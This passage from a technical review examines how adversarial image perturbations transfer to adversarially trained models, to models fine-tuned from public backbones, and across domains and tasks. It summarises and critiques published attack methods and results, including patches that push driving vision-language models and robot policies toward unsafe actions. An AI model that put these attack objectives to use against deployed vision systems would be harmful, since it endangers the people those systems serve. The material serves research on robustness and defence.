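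*Defense That Attacks* offers a different explanation, based on maps of which pixels influence the prediction. In one example, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 responds to an ostrich's head, body and legs, while the ordinary version responds more to feather texture and background. Perturbations that disrupt large features like the head and body might affect many networks. However, the maps cover only a few images, and this explanation does not by itself account for why stronger adversarial training makes transfer to ordinary networks worse.

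### Testing defended models with undefended sources

Most evaluations of transfer attacks use only source networks trained without adversarial examples, even when the target is adversarially trained. Wang and colleagues, for example, crafted examples against four such networks together, and these raised an adversarially trained target's error only to 43.4%. A low transfer rate in such a test may reflect a mismatch between source and target as much as the target's robustness.

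Fenaux and colleagues estimate that this practice can understate the damage to defended models by a factor of 3.73. The figure comes from CIFAR-10, where defended targets misclassify 12.28% of clean images. The most effective attack from undefended sources, OPS, raises the error to 16.89%, an increase of 4.61 points. The most effective attack from a defended source, VNI-FGSM on the median model, raises it to 29.47%, an increase of 17.19 points:

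$$\frac{29.47-12.28}{16.89-12.28} = \frac{17.19}{4.61} \approx 3.73$$

The factor applies to added errors, and total error is only 1.7 times as high. It also compares two different attacks. That comparison suits an attacker who can choose the best attack available, but it does not isolate the effect of the source. With VNI-FGSM alone, switching from undefended sources to the median defended one raises the added error about fivefold, from 3.40 to 17.19 points.

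On ImageNet, the corresponding increase is from 3.67 to 8.07 points, a factor of 2.2. Fenaux and colleagues report a factor of 2.15 because their calculation lets the defender sometimes use an undefended model.

Djilani and colleagues also found that attacks transfer better to robust targets when the source is robust. Across four robust targets and eleven attacks, robust sources raised the success rate by an average of 6.4 percentage points. Against Swin-L, the most robust target, MI-FGSM succeeded on only 8.9% of images with the robust source at the budget tested, up from 0.5% with the ordinary source.

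Gradient similarity may explain why matching helps. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of robust targets were closer to those of robust sources than to those of ordinary ones, even when the architectures and sizes differed greatly. A target that combines a robust network with an ordinary one also fits this pattern. Although it ranks second in RobustBench, MI-FGSM from the ordinary source fooled it on 2.0% of images, about four times the rate for Swin-L as a target.

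A defended source therefore gives a more realistic test of a defended target, but it can also make a weak attack look strong. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* warns that the choice of source alone can produce high success rates. Comparisons between attacks need to use the same source, and estimating the risk to a target requires several kinds of source.

### Choosing a source for an unknown target

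It is unclear whether a more robust source is always better against defended targets. Springer and colleagues found that targeted attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often as the source's robustness increased. Fenaux and colleagues found no clear relationship between source robustness and attack success among ten defended CIFAR-10 sources, with correlations between −0.5 and 0.5 depending on the attack. With only ten sources, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so their test could have missed a moderate effect.

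An attacker who does not know whether the target is defended has to compromise between the two cases. Fenaux and colleagues treat this as a game in which the attacker and the defender each choose a defended or undefended model. The target's error rates for VNI-FGSM on ImageNet are as follows.

| Source | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

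If the defender uses an undefended model with probability $q$, the attacker's two choices give the same expected error when

$$58.16q + 30.01(1-q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1-q)$$

The solution is $q \approx 0.215$, with an expected error of 36.07%. A defender who always uses a defended model, and tells the attacker so, has an error of 36.41%, so varying the choice and keeping it secret lowers the error by only 0.34 points. Replacing the median defended source with the most robust one changes the error by about as much. The attacker has far more to lose from a wrong guess, because a defended source causes 23 points less error than an undefended one if the target is undefended.

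## Do attacks on a public pretrained model fool models fine-tuned from it?

Adversarial examples made on a public pretrained model often fool models fine-tuned from it, even if the attacker knows nothing about the new task. With a perturbation budget of 10/255, the strongest attack makes fine-tuned vision transformers misclassify more than 90% of images on average across ten datasets. Adversarially pretraining the backbone kept the error below 45% in one test but only slightly weakened the attack in another. It is less clear whether changing more of the backbone's weights helps, and in one experiment longer fine-tuning made the model more vulnerable.

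### Ways to adapt a backbone

A backbone, often called an encoder in papers, turns an image into a list of numbers called features. Developers can adapt a downloaded backbone to a new "downstream" task in several ways.

- **Linear probing** freezes the backbone's weights and trains one new linear layer that turns the features into labels.
- **Full fine-tuning** starts from the pretrained weights and updates all of them, along with the new final layer.
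- **Parameter-efficient tuning** freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones. AdaptFormer, for example, places small trainable modules beside a transformer's fully connected layers.

LoRA, another parameter-efficient method, replaces a weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$ and trains only the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. If $W$ is 768 by 768 and the thin side is 8, $B$ and $A$ together hold 12,288 values, compared with 589,824 in $W$.

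Linear probing shows most simply why a weakness can survive. Let $g(x)$ be the backbone's features for image $x$, and let $w_j$ be the new layer's weights for class $j$. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the features by $\Delta g = g(x+\delta) - g(x)$. The new classifier then scores a wrong class $j$ above the correct class $y$ if

$$(w_j - w_y)\cdot \Delta g > m_j$$

where $m_j$ is the lead that $y$ had over $j$ on the clean image. The attacker does not know the weights $w$ or even the list of classes, but can compute $\Delta g$ exactly from the public backbone. A large shift will probably push some wrong class ahead, although a shift in a direction that the new layer ignores has no effect.

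Full fine-tuning also changes $g$, so the attacker's $\Delta g$ is only an estimate. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) argues that the two models are still closely linked, because each output of the fine-tuned model may be roughly a weighted sum of the pretrained model's outputs. This is consistent with the 60-detector study's finding that shared pretraining raises transfer.

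### One perturbation for every image

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, computed a single perturbation on each pretrained model and added it to every downstream image. Their basic attack strengthens the output of the backbone's first layer, $g_1$, until it drowns out useful detail:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\|g_1(x+\delta)\|_2^2\right]$$

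The attack targets the first layer because early layers, which detect edges and textures, changed least during fine-tuning. The full version also optimises the perturbation on random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, to keep it from fitting ImageNet photographs too closely.

The table shows error rates over all images, in percent, averaged over ten downstream datasets at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255). The ordinary attack, UAP, pushes ImageNet images across the pretrained model's decision boundaries. The ResNets were pretrained with contrastive learning, and the transformer with MAE, which trains a model to fill in hidden parts of images.

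| Pretrained model | UAP | Ban and Dong's attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 55.2 | 77.8 |
| ResNet-101 | 43.9 | 72.2 |
| ViT-B/16 (MAE) | 55.2 | 95.3 |

The averages combine tasks with very different error rates. For ResNet-101, the error ranges from 11% on one dataset to 95% on another. The rates also slightly overstate the attack's success, because Ban and Dong tested each perturbation at four stages of its optimisation and reported the best result.

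An attack's success on the original task does not reliably predict its success after fine-tuning. On ImageNet, UAP causes an error rate of 88.1% for ResNet-101, compared with 37.4% for the basic first-layer attack. On the downstream tasks, the first-layer attack is more effective, with an error rate of 67.0% compared with 43.9% for UAP.

Ban and Dong attribute this to how similar an attack's gradients are across images. The average cosine similarity is 0.61 for the first-layer attack and 0.002 for UAP, so the first-layer perturbation should depend less on the images used to make it. But a variant of UAP that adds momentum has the lowest similarity of the attacks they compared (0.0008) and still reaches 59.4% downstream, second only to the first-layer attack. Gradient similarity can therefore be only part of the explanation.

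Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, used a different attack, AdvEncoder, on 14 types of pretrained ResNet-18. They trained a generator network to produce one perturbation that moves an image's features far from their original position and alters the image's fine texture. The attacker needs neither the pretraining images nor the downstream images, and can train the generator on an unrelated set of images.

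At a budget of 10/255, the average success rate was 79% for backbones pretrained on CIFAR-10 and 74% for those pretrained on ImageNet. These averages cover four downstream datasets and two training sets for the generator. For ImageNet backbones adapted to STL-10, success averaged 57% with a generator trained on CIFAR-10 and 64% with one trained on ImageNet.

Zhou, Hu and colleagues also report that their perturbations transfer between backbones with different pretraining methods or datasets. Some of the perturbations' success on downstream models may therefore be ordinary transfer, which does not require shared weights.

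Both attacks are untargeted. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) extends the approach to targeted attacks.

### Full fine-tuning and parameter-efficient tuning

Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, made a separate perturbation for each image, which gives the attacker more freedom than one perturbation for all. Their attack, DTA, works on vision transformers, which represent an image as a set of vectors called tokens. It tries to turn every token at layer $k$ away from its original direction by minimising the average cosine similarity:

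$$\mathcal{L}^k = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\left(g_k(x)_t,\; g_k(x+\delta)_t\right)$$

Here $T$ is the set of tokens and $g_k(x)_t$ is token $t$ at layer $k$. DTA first attacks layer 1. If the similarity stays above 0.25, it attacks the middle and deep layers together, picks the four layers whose tokens changed direction most, and restarts the attack on only those four.

Zheng, Ma and colleagues tested three ViT-Base models pretrained on ImageNet, one each with MAE, DINO and AugReg (a supervised method). They adapted each model to ten datasets using full fine-tuning, LoRA and AdaptFormer. The table gives average error rates over all images, in percent, at a perturbation budget of 10/255. PAP is Ban and Dong's attack.

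| Attack | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | AugReg | 34.4 | 45.6 | 47.8 |
| PAP | MAE | 94.7 | 95.4 | 95.0 |
| PAP | DINO | 23.0 | 48.7 | 56.7 |
| DTA | AugReg | 96.4 | 95.8 | 95.2 |
| DTA | MAE | 94.8 | 95.6 | 94.9 |
| DTA | DINO | 88.1 | 94.3 | 95.9 |

PAP reaches a 95% error rate on MAE transformers, but not on DINO or AugReg ones. DTA can turn the tokens furthest at layers 1 to 3 for MAE, 7 to 9 for DINO, and 11 and 12 for AugReg, so an attack on the first layer suits MAE. The AugReg result also complicates Ban and Dong's reasoning, because the deepest layers usually change most in fine-tuning, yet DTA still succeeds on fully fine-tuned AugReg models.

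Zheng, Ma and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient tuning leaves models more vulnerable than full fine-tuning. DTA's averages over the three pretraining methods support this only weakly, at 93.1% for full fine-tuning, 95.2% for LoRA and 95.3% for AdaptFormer. The whole difference comes from the DINO models. For those models, two datasets, CIFAR-10 and the house-number collection SVHN, account for about nine tenths of the gap between full fine-tuning and LoRA. On SVHN, their error rate under DTA is 37% after full fine-tuning and 78% after LoRA.

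DTA may be too strong to reveal a difference. A classifier that gives the same answer for every image gets 90% wrong on a balanced dataset with ten classes and 99% wrong with a hundred. Its error rate over these ten datasets would average about 96%, close to most of DTA's results. On fully fine-tuned MAE models, for example, DTA causes error rates of 89.9% on CIFAR-10 and 98.8% on CIFAR-100, about what guessing would give.

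The weaker attack, PAP, leaves more room for a difference and supports the conclusion better. Under PAP, error rates are higher with LoRA than with full fine-tuning, by 11 points for AugReg and 26 points for DINO. If the LoRA models were also less accurate on clean images, that could explain part of the increase.

### Detection, captioning and question answering

Attacks on a backbone can also transfer to systems that do more than classify. *As Firm As Their Foundations* attacks CLIP's image encoder at a budget of 8/255 and tests the resulting images on more than 20 systems built on CLIP. Like DTA, the attack turns the features of each image patch away from their original direction, but at every layer and for 250 steps.

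These tasks have no single error rate, so the table gives each system's usual score before and after an attack on CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder. Higher scores are better, but their scales differ.

| Task and system | Score | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation, SAN (ViT-B) | Overlap with the correct regions | 54.1 | 6.1 |
| Detection of familiar classes, Detic | Average precision | 51.1 | 20.1 |
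| Detection of new classes, Detic | Average precision | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| Captioning, LLaVA | CIDEr, similarity to human captions | 106.9 | 57.0 |
| Question answering, LLaVA | Accuracy | 54.1 | 37.6 |

Attacks made on a ConvNeXt-L encoder, the more damaging source, reduce the six detectors to an average of 29% of their clean score on classes seen in detection training and 14% on classes absent from it. The difference is probably because detection of new classes depends entirely on what CLIP learned.

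The attacks hurt question answering least, with the two systems keeping 67% of their clean accuracy on average. The paper suggests this is because such systems can often guess an answer from the wording of the question. Both also use a larger CLIP encoder than the ones attacked, which may help but cannot be the whole explanation, because a version of SAN with a larger encoder still falls from 57.7 to 14.4.

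An attack usually does more damage when it uses the same encoder as the target model. SAN with ViT-B scores 6.1 when the attack uses ViT-B and 30.8 when it uses ConvNeXt-L. The ConvNeXt-L version of FC-CLIP, a segmentation system, scores 24.8 under the ViT-B attack and 0.9 under the ConvNeXt-L attack. Exceptions include two ViT-B segmentation systems that the ConvNeXt-L attack damages slightly more.

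The public encoder can even be a better source than another finished system. CAT-Seg, another segmentation system with the ViT-B encoder, scores 38.8 under an attack on SAN's training loss and 6.6 under the attack on CLIP's features. The attacks differ in objective as well as source, so part of the advantage may come from attacking features rather than a training loss.

### Visible patches on driving models and robots

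Recent tests of shared encoders in driving and robotics use visible patches. A patch can change the pixels it covers by any amount, so its success rates are not comparable to those of small perturbations. Zhou, Hu and colleagues tested both on the same ImageNet-pretrained backbones and downstream tasks. Patches covering 3% of the image succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 74% for perturbations of 10/255.

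In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2025) placed patches on bus shelters and billboards in a driving simulator. They tested Dolphins, LeapVAD and OmniDrive, three models that read camera images and recommend actions in words. According to the paper, Dolphins and LeapVAD use CLIP encoders, and OmniDrive uses EVA-CLIP, a related encoder. In the crosswalk scenario, they counted an attack as successful on a video frame if the model recommended the unsafe action that the patch was designed to cause.

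| Patch made on ↓ / Tested on → | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

Transfer success averages 63.7% between the two CLIP models and 65.2% between a CLIP model and OmniDrive. The highway results follow the same pattern, at 66.8% and 67.8%. These rates do not support Fernandez and colleagues' conclusion that a shared CLIP encoder strengthens transfer.

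The paper bases its conclusion on a different measure, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. For LeapVAD patches tested on OmniDrive, that ratio is 72.1/71.7, or about 1.01, but the paper gives 0.85. Correcting it narrows the advantage of the CLIP pair from 0.07 to 0.03. Each success rate comes from five simulated drives with 8 to 12 frames each, too few for such a small difference to be meaningful. The paper's comparison of the models also lists LeapVAD's encoder as Qwen-VL, so it is unclear how much the models in the supposed CLIP pair share.

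Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, because they attack the public models that developers fine-tuned into robot control policies. The public models answer questions about images, while the policies turn a camera image and an instruction into robot movements. The adversarial patches cover 5% of the image. The table shows how often each policy completed its tasks in simulation, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

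| Robot policy | Public ancestor | No patch | Random patch | Attack patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Prismatic-7B | 68.8% | 49.0% | 33.2% |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | 93.1% | 67.6% | 46.0% |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | 96.6% | 94.6% | 93.6% |

A random patch causes more than half of the total drop for OpenVLA and UniVLA. The attack itself adds 16 points to the drop for OpenVLA and 22 for UniVLA.

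Tests with patches made on other public models confirm that ancestry affects transfer. OpenVLA completes 33.2% of tasks with a patch made on its ancestor, Prismatic-7B, and 43.8% with one made on LLaVA-1.5, which has the same type of language model but a different image encoder. With a patch made on PaliGemma, it completes 48.7%, almost the same as with a random patch.

The attack barely affects π0.5. Pang and colleagues suggest this may be because its training changed much of PaliGemma and because it produces movements through many small corrections, which may smooth out errors. They did not test these explanations separately. Random patches hardly affect π0.5 either, so it may tolerate a partly blocked view better than the other policies. Training the same kind of policy with PaliGemma frozen would show whether the changed weights are responsible.

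### What lowers inheritance?

Longer fine-tuning does not reliably protect a model from these attacks. When Ban and Dong fine-tuned a model on STL-10, its clean accuracy rose from 95.4% to 97.0% between the fifth and nineteenth passes over the training data, but its accuracy under attack fell from 55.0% to 29.0%. The weights presumably moved further from those of the public model, so distance from that model is not enough to protect against the attack. The result needs repeating on more tasks.

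The comparison of full fine-tuning with LoRA suggests that changing more of the backbone can help, at least against a weaker attack. Changing only the last layer seems to help little, even with adversarial training. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests this on a traffic-sign task, where the AdvEncoder and PAP attacks both still succeeded more than half the time on average. Removing weights from the backbone also helped little. The attacks weakened only slightly once at least 60% of the weights were gone, and by then clean accuracy had fallen by nearly 30%.

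Adversarial training that updates the backbone is more promising. Zheng, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned models on CIFAR-10 using DTA examples with a budget of 4/255, then attacked them with DTA at 10/255. The AugReg model kept 87.8% accuracy, compared with 8.1% after ordinary fine-tuning. Training on PAP examples instead gave 97.9% accuracy against PAP but only 26.3% against DTA, so the defence can be specific to the attack used in training. The DTA-trained model was less accurate on clean images, at 90.5% compared with 97.7% for the PAP-trained model.

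Zhou, Li and colleagues try to lessen this drawback with a method called Gen-AF. It trains the whole model on adversarial examples but changes the backbone slowly, then retrains on clean images only the layers that matter least for robustness.

Developers can also start from a robust backbone. Zheng, Ma and colleagues tested models fine-tuned from an XCiT transformer adversarially pretrained on ImageNet at 8/255. The error rate under attack, which includes mistakes the models would make on clean images, was below 30% after full fine-tuning and below 45% after LoRA. LoRA's rate was almost 10 points higher at similar clean accuracy, which is firmer evidence for a difference between the tuning methods than DTA's results on ordinary backbones. But they did not test an ordinary XCiT, so the low rates may partly reflect the architecture.

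Adversarial training helped less when Zhou, Hu and colleagues used it to train a ResNet-18 backbone on ImageNet and then adapted the backbone to CIFAR-10. It only slightly weakened AdvEncoder's perturbations, which succeeded again at a higher attack strength, and it had no effect on patches.

Backbone size may also matter. In tests by Zheng, Ma and colleagues, models fine-tuned from ViT-Small had an average error of 93.1% under DTA across four datasets, compared with 75.3% for those fine-tuned from ViT-Large. The result for ViT-Base lies between the two, but it conflicts with the paper's main results for the same model, which makes the trend less certain.

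A cleaner experiment would fine-tune one backbone on one dataset, varying the number of trainable layers and the length of training separately. It would count only images the fine-tuned model classified correctly before the attack, and it would use attacks weak enough to keep the error rate well below that of random guessing. It would also need a second backbone with the same architecture and training data but different starting weights. The difference between the two backbones' transfer rates would measure how much the inherited weights add to ordinary transfer.

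## Do perturbations carry over to other image domains and other tasks?

Perturbations often carry over to other kinds of images, other label sets and other tasks, but usually with less effect. The transfer rate falls only slightly when just the attacker's training images change. At a budget of 10/255, switching from ImageNet photographs to paintings lowers the average rate from 82% to 77%. Changing what the source model has learned has a much larger effect. Replacing an ImageNet source with a chest X-ray network lowers the rate on one target from 86% to 47%. Attacks on a network's internal features lose less of their effect under such changes than attacks on its predictions do.

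The attacker's setup can differ from the target's in three ways. The attacker may train on images from another domain, such as paintings. The source and target models may use different labels. They may perform different tasks, as when the source is a classifier and the target is an object detector. These differences often occur together, since a classifier of bird species differs from an ImageNet classifier in both images and labels. Wang and colleagues call cross-domain transfer the hardest setting because the task and the image content both change.

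### Perturbations learned from paintings and comics

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a generator, a network that turns any image into an adversarial example in one pass. Later papers call this attack CDA (cross-domain attack). During training, the generator alters a painting or comic within the perturbation budget. A fixed pretrained classifier then scores both versions, and the generator adjusts its weights to increase

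$$\mathrm{CE}\left(D(x^{adv}) - D(x),\; y\right)$$

Here $D$ gives the classifier's scores, $\mathrm{CE}$ is the cross-entropy loss and $y$ is the label the classifier gives the original image, so the attacker needs no labelled data. Subtracting the original scores makes the loss depend on how much the perturbation changes them. The subtraction raised average transfer to four other networks from 73% to 81% when ResNet-152 was the source and the training images were paintings.

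The next table shows the percentage of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images on which the perturbation changed the target's label, at a budget of 10/255. All source and target classifiers are ImageNet networks, and only the generator's training images differ.

| Generator's training images | Between VGG-16 and VGG-19 | VGG → ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 → VGG | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 99.3 | 52.8 | 94.3 | 82.2 |
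| Comics | 99.4 | 50.4 | 88.9 | 79.6 |
| Paintings | 98.9 | 44.4 | 86.4 | 76.6 |

Training on a different image domain lowers success rates by three to six percentage points on average. The paper's abstract gives success rates of about 99%, but at this budget only white-box attacks and transfer between the two very similar VGG networks come close to that. All the rates above 99% in its supplement are for white-box attacks.

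The attacker in this test still has an ImageNet classifier. For a harder test, Naseer, Khan and colleagues used CheXNet, a DenseNet-121 trained to diagnose pneumonia from X-rays, as the source. The table again gives the percentage of labels changed, averaged over three ImageNet targets (VGG-19, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121).

| Perturbation | 10/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random Gaussian noise | 19.6 | 27.6 | 49.4 |
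| Generator trained on chest X-rays | 27.8 | 42.8 | 69.9 |
| Generator trained on paintings | 35.9 | 52.8 | 73.3 |
| Generator trained on comics | 38.0 | 56.6 | 77.2 |

The generators change more labels than noise does at every budget, so a pneumonia detector and an ImageNet classifier share some weaknesses. But at 10/255, the X-ray generator's rate is only eight percentage points higher than that of noise. The paper's headline rates for this setting, about 88% and 72%, come from the 32/255 budget, where noise alone changes 40% to 61% of labels.

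VGG-19 is a target in both tests. With ResNet-152 as the source, generators trained on paintings change 86% of VGG-19's labels at 10/255, and those trained on comics change 89%. With CheXNet as the source, the figures are 47% and 48%. The source's training seems to matter much more than the generator's training images, although the two sources also differ in architecture.

### From ImageNet to birds, cars and house numbers

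Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, reversed the direction. Their attack, BIA, trains a generator on ImageNet and then applies it to images from other datasets. It ignores the source's predictions and instead minimises

$$\cos\left(f_L(x^{adv}),\; f_L(x)\right)$$

where $f_L$ gives the features at a middle layer $L$. One variant, domain-agnostic attention, gives more weight to the parts of the image where the layer's average response is strongest. Another, random normalisation, varies the brightness and contrast of the training images to imitate other datasets.

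The table gives accuracy after attacks with DenseNet-169 as the source and a budget of 10/255, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. The ImageNet row is the in-domain baseline and excludes DenseNet-169 itself. The second row averages nine classifiers of bird species, car models and aircraft types.

| Test images | No attack | DIM | CDA | BIA | BIA with attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 73.91 | 12.46 | 14.35 | 12.98 | 8.01 |
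| Birds, cars and aircraft | 90.85 | 68.06 | 61.91 | 29.23 | 20.75 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN | 85.42 | 73.02 | 65.14 | 66.73 | 67.32 |

Every attack weakens outside ImageNet. BIA removes 82% of the clean accuracy on ImageNet, 68% on birds, cars and aircraft, and an average of 22% on the four simpler datasets. Results vary widely among those four. With VGG-16 as the source, BIA cuts accuracy from 74.3% to 22.5% on CIFAR-100 but only from 96.0% to 90.4% on SVHN's house numbers.

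DIM, CDA and BIA are almost equally strong on ImageNet, so one could not predict BIA's large lead on birds, cars and aircraft from ImageNet results. CDA and BIA use the same generator architecture, but CDA attacks the source network's final scores while BIA attacks a middle layer. BIA's lead over CDA therefore supports the idea that features carry over better than predictions. On the four simpler datasets, BIA beats CDA with three of the four source networks, but not with DenseNet-169.

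The bird, car and aircraft classifiers may be unusually vulnerable to transferred perturbations. They use ResNet-50 and two related backbones, which developers usually start from ImageNet weights, so shared pretraining could account for some of the transfer. Image size could also contribute, since their images are 448 pixels wide and those in CIFAR and SVHN are 32. Testing the same architectures with and without ImageNet pretraining, at one image size, would separate these effects from the change of domain.

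Two later attacks, tested on the same nine classifiers at the same budget, improve little, if at all, on BIA's attention variant from 2022. With VGG-16 as the source, *NAT* leaves 40.94% accuracy, compared with 40.65% for the attention variant. With DenseNet-169, the attack in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024) leaves 20.25%, compared with 20.75%. Both papers report larger gains over the basic version of BIA, which leaves 50.93% with VGG-16 and 29.23% with DenseNet-169.

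### When the two models share no labels

Different label sets are mainly a problem for targeted attacks, because the source model may lack the label that the attacker wants the target model to predict. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer...?* (Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues, 2021) solves this by using a similar label that the source model does have.

Both tests use 30 broad classes, each made from five ImageNet classes, with 15 for the source models and the other 15 for the target models. In Test 1, the source and target classes both include some dogs, cats and vehicles. Test 2 is harder because all the dogs are in the source classes and all the cats are in the target classes.

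The attacker first runs ordinary images from the source models' classes through the target and records its predictions. If the target often labels trains as "large vehicle", then "train" can stand in for "large vehicle". The attacker then perturbs an image towards "train" on the source models and checks whether the target predicts "large vehicle". Only the preparation requires queries to the target.

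Inkawhich and colleagues compared two ways of computing the perturbation. The baseline is targeted MI-FGSM, which raises the source's final score for the stand-in label. The alternative, the feature distribution attack (FDA), maximises

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{L}|}\sum_{\ell\in\mathcal{L}} \left[ p\left(y_s \mid f_\ell(x+\delta)\right) + \eta\,\frac{\|f_\ell(x+\delta)-f_\ell(x)\|_2}{\|f_\ell(x)\|_2} \right]$$

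over a set of layers $\mathcal{L}$. The first term is the probability, according to a small classifier trained on layer $\ell$, that the features come from the stand-in class $y_s$. The second term rewards moving the features away from those of the clean image, and $\eta$ sets its weight.

Both attacks ran for ten steps with a budget of 16/255, using a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 together as sources. They started from images that the target classifies correctly. The table gives the error rate and the targeted success rate, in percent, averaged over six target networks.

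| Chosen label and stand-in | MI-FGSM, error | MI-FGSM, targeted | FDA, error | FDA, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1: large vehicle, via small vehicle | 26.3 | 6.2 | 75.8 | 65.3 |
| Test 1: average of 11 pairs | 27.1 | 7.3 | 63.5 | 32.5 |
| Test 2: large vehicle, via train | 29.5 | 8.1 | 60.8 | 44.8 |
| Test 2: average of 10 pairs | 27.1 | 5.2 | 54.5 | 21.1 |

FDA causes at least twice as many errors as MI-FGSM on average, and its advantage in targeted success is even larger. Inkawhich and colleagues picked the pairs with the strongest links between labels, so these are favourable cases. Success also depends on the starting image. Attacks towards "snake", using "lizard" as the stand-in, succeeded on 84% of monkey images but only 32% of clothing images.

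In a separate experiment, Inkawhich and colleagues used models trained on ImageNet to attack classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of 365 types of scene, at the same perturbation budget. Eight of the chosen labels, such as "volcano", exist in both datasets and provide a same-label baseline. The other twelve have only a related ImageNet label, such as "coral reef" for "deep ocean".

| Chosen label | MI-FGSM, error | MI-FGSM, targeted | FDA, error | FDA, targeted |
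|---|---|---|---|---|
| In both datasets | 58.2 | 3.1 | 88.8 | 43.7 |
| Only in Places365 | 57.6 | 2.3 | 83.7 | 26.4 |

FDA's targeted success is 17 points lower without the exact label, but its error is only five points lower. The labels in the two groups also differ in other ways, and success varies widely within each group, so 17 points is a rough estimate of the effect of losing the exact label.

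*Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests targeted transfer when the images also come from a different domain. Its attack uses an ImageNet ResNet-50 as the source and makes an SVHN classifier predict the chosen label on 19.26% of images, compared with 2.00% and 9.87% for two earlier methods. SVHN has ten labels, so random predictions would match the chosen one about 10% of the time.

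### Why features transfer where labels do not

A classifier's last layer combines features into scores for one particular set of labels, so the source's boundary between "lizard" and "insect" is irrelevant to a target that has neither label. But a target that recognises snakes may still respond to scaly skin, so adding a lizard's features can push the target's prediction towards "snake". Inkawhich and colleagues offer this explanation for FDA's advantage, and also suggest that beetles and spiders share features such as thin, jointed legs.

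Their data give some support for this, since the links between source and target labels were similar across target architectures, which suggests that the links come mainly from the images. But a strong link is not enough for a targeted attack. The Test 1 targets often label boats as "large vehicle", yet FDA with "boat" as the stand-in produced that label only 2.1% of the time. It still caused errors on 59.9% of images, so the perturbation disrupted features that the target uses without supplying the ones it needs for "large vehicle".

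### From classification to detection and segmentation

An object detector draws a box around each object and labels it, while a segmentation model assigns every pixel to an object or region. Researchers usually score detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which falls when a detector misses objects, misplaces boxes or reports objects that are not there. For segmentation they use the Jaccard index, or intersection over union (IoU), which divides the overlap between the predicted and true regions by their combined area. Neither score measures how many images fool the model, so a drop in either is not a transfer rate.

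Naseer and colleagues made their 2021 attacks on the classifier DeiT-B and tested them against two transformers that do other tasks. DETR detects objects, and DINO, a self-supervised transformer, can outline objects through its attention maps even though it was not trained for segmentation. As a same-task baseline, the table gives the average share of labels changed on nine ImageNet classifiers. All attacks have a budget of 16/255.

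| Attack on DeiT-B | Nine classifiers, labels changed | DETR, mAP | DINO, Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.5 | 42.7 |
| DIM | 65.1% | 19.9 | 32.0 |
| DIM on all blocks, with added modules | 87.2% | 11.1 | 31.0 |

The stronger attack removes 71% of DETR's score, so the damage clearly carries over to detection. DINO loses only about a quarter of its score under either attack. Compared with the weaker attack, the stronger one changes 22 percentage points more of the classifiers' labels but lowers DINO's score by just one more point. Naseer and colleagues say that transfer to DINO increases well with the size of the source model, but under the stronger attack DINO scores 31.4, 31.3 and 31.0 for their three sizes of DeiT source. Random noise at the same perturbation budget would be a useful comparison, since it might cause much of DINO's drop.

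Attacks can also transfer from networks that are not classifiers. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2022) trained networks without labels to restore images that had been rotated and altered with adversarial noise. At a larger budget of 0.1 (about 26/255), attacks made on these networks lowered DETR's mAP on COCO, a standard detection dataset, from 39.7 to 14.6 when the source had trained on COCO images. Sources trained on comics and paintings lowered it slightly further, to 13.3 and 11.9. Training on the target's own domain therefore gave no advantage here, though the painting collection was also about twice as large as the COCO set. DINO was again less affected, with its score on video frames falling from 61.8 to between 46.9 and 48.9.

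Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, designed an attack specifically for transfer between tasks. It lowers the standard deviation of the features at one layer of an ImageNet classifier, much as lowering the contrast of a photograph makes objects harder to see. Lu and colleagues explain why this could work with a simplified model whose output is $y = w\cdot a$, where $a$ holds the features and $w$ the weights. A small step that reduces the standard deviation changes the output by an amount

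$$\Delta y \propto -\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w,a)}{\mathrm{Std}(a)}$$

The covariance is positive when the features match the pattern encoded in the weights. The attack then weakens the output, whether that output represents a class, a box or a region. Real networks apply many nonlinear layers after the attacked one, so the formula only motivates the method.

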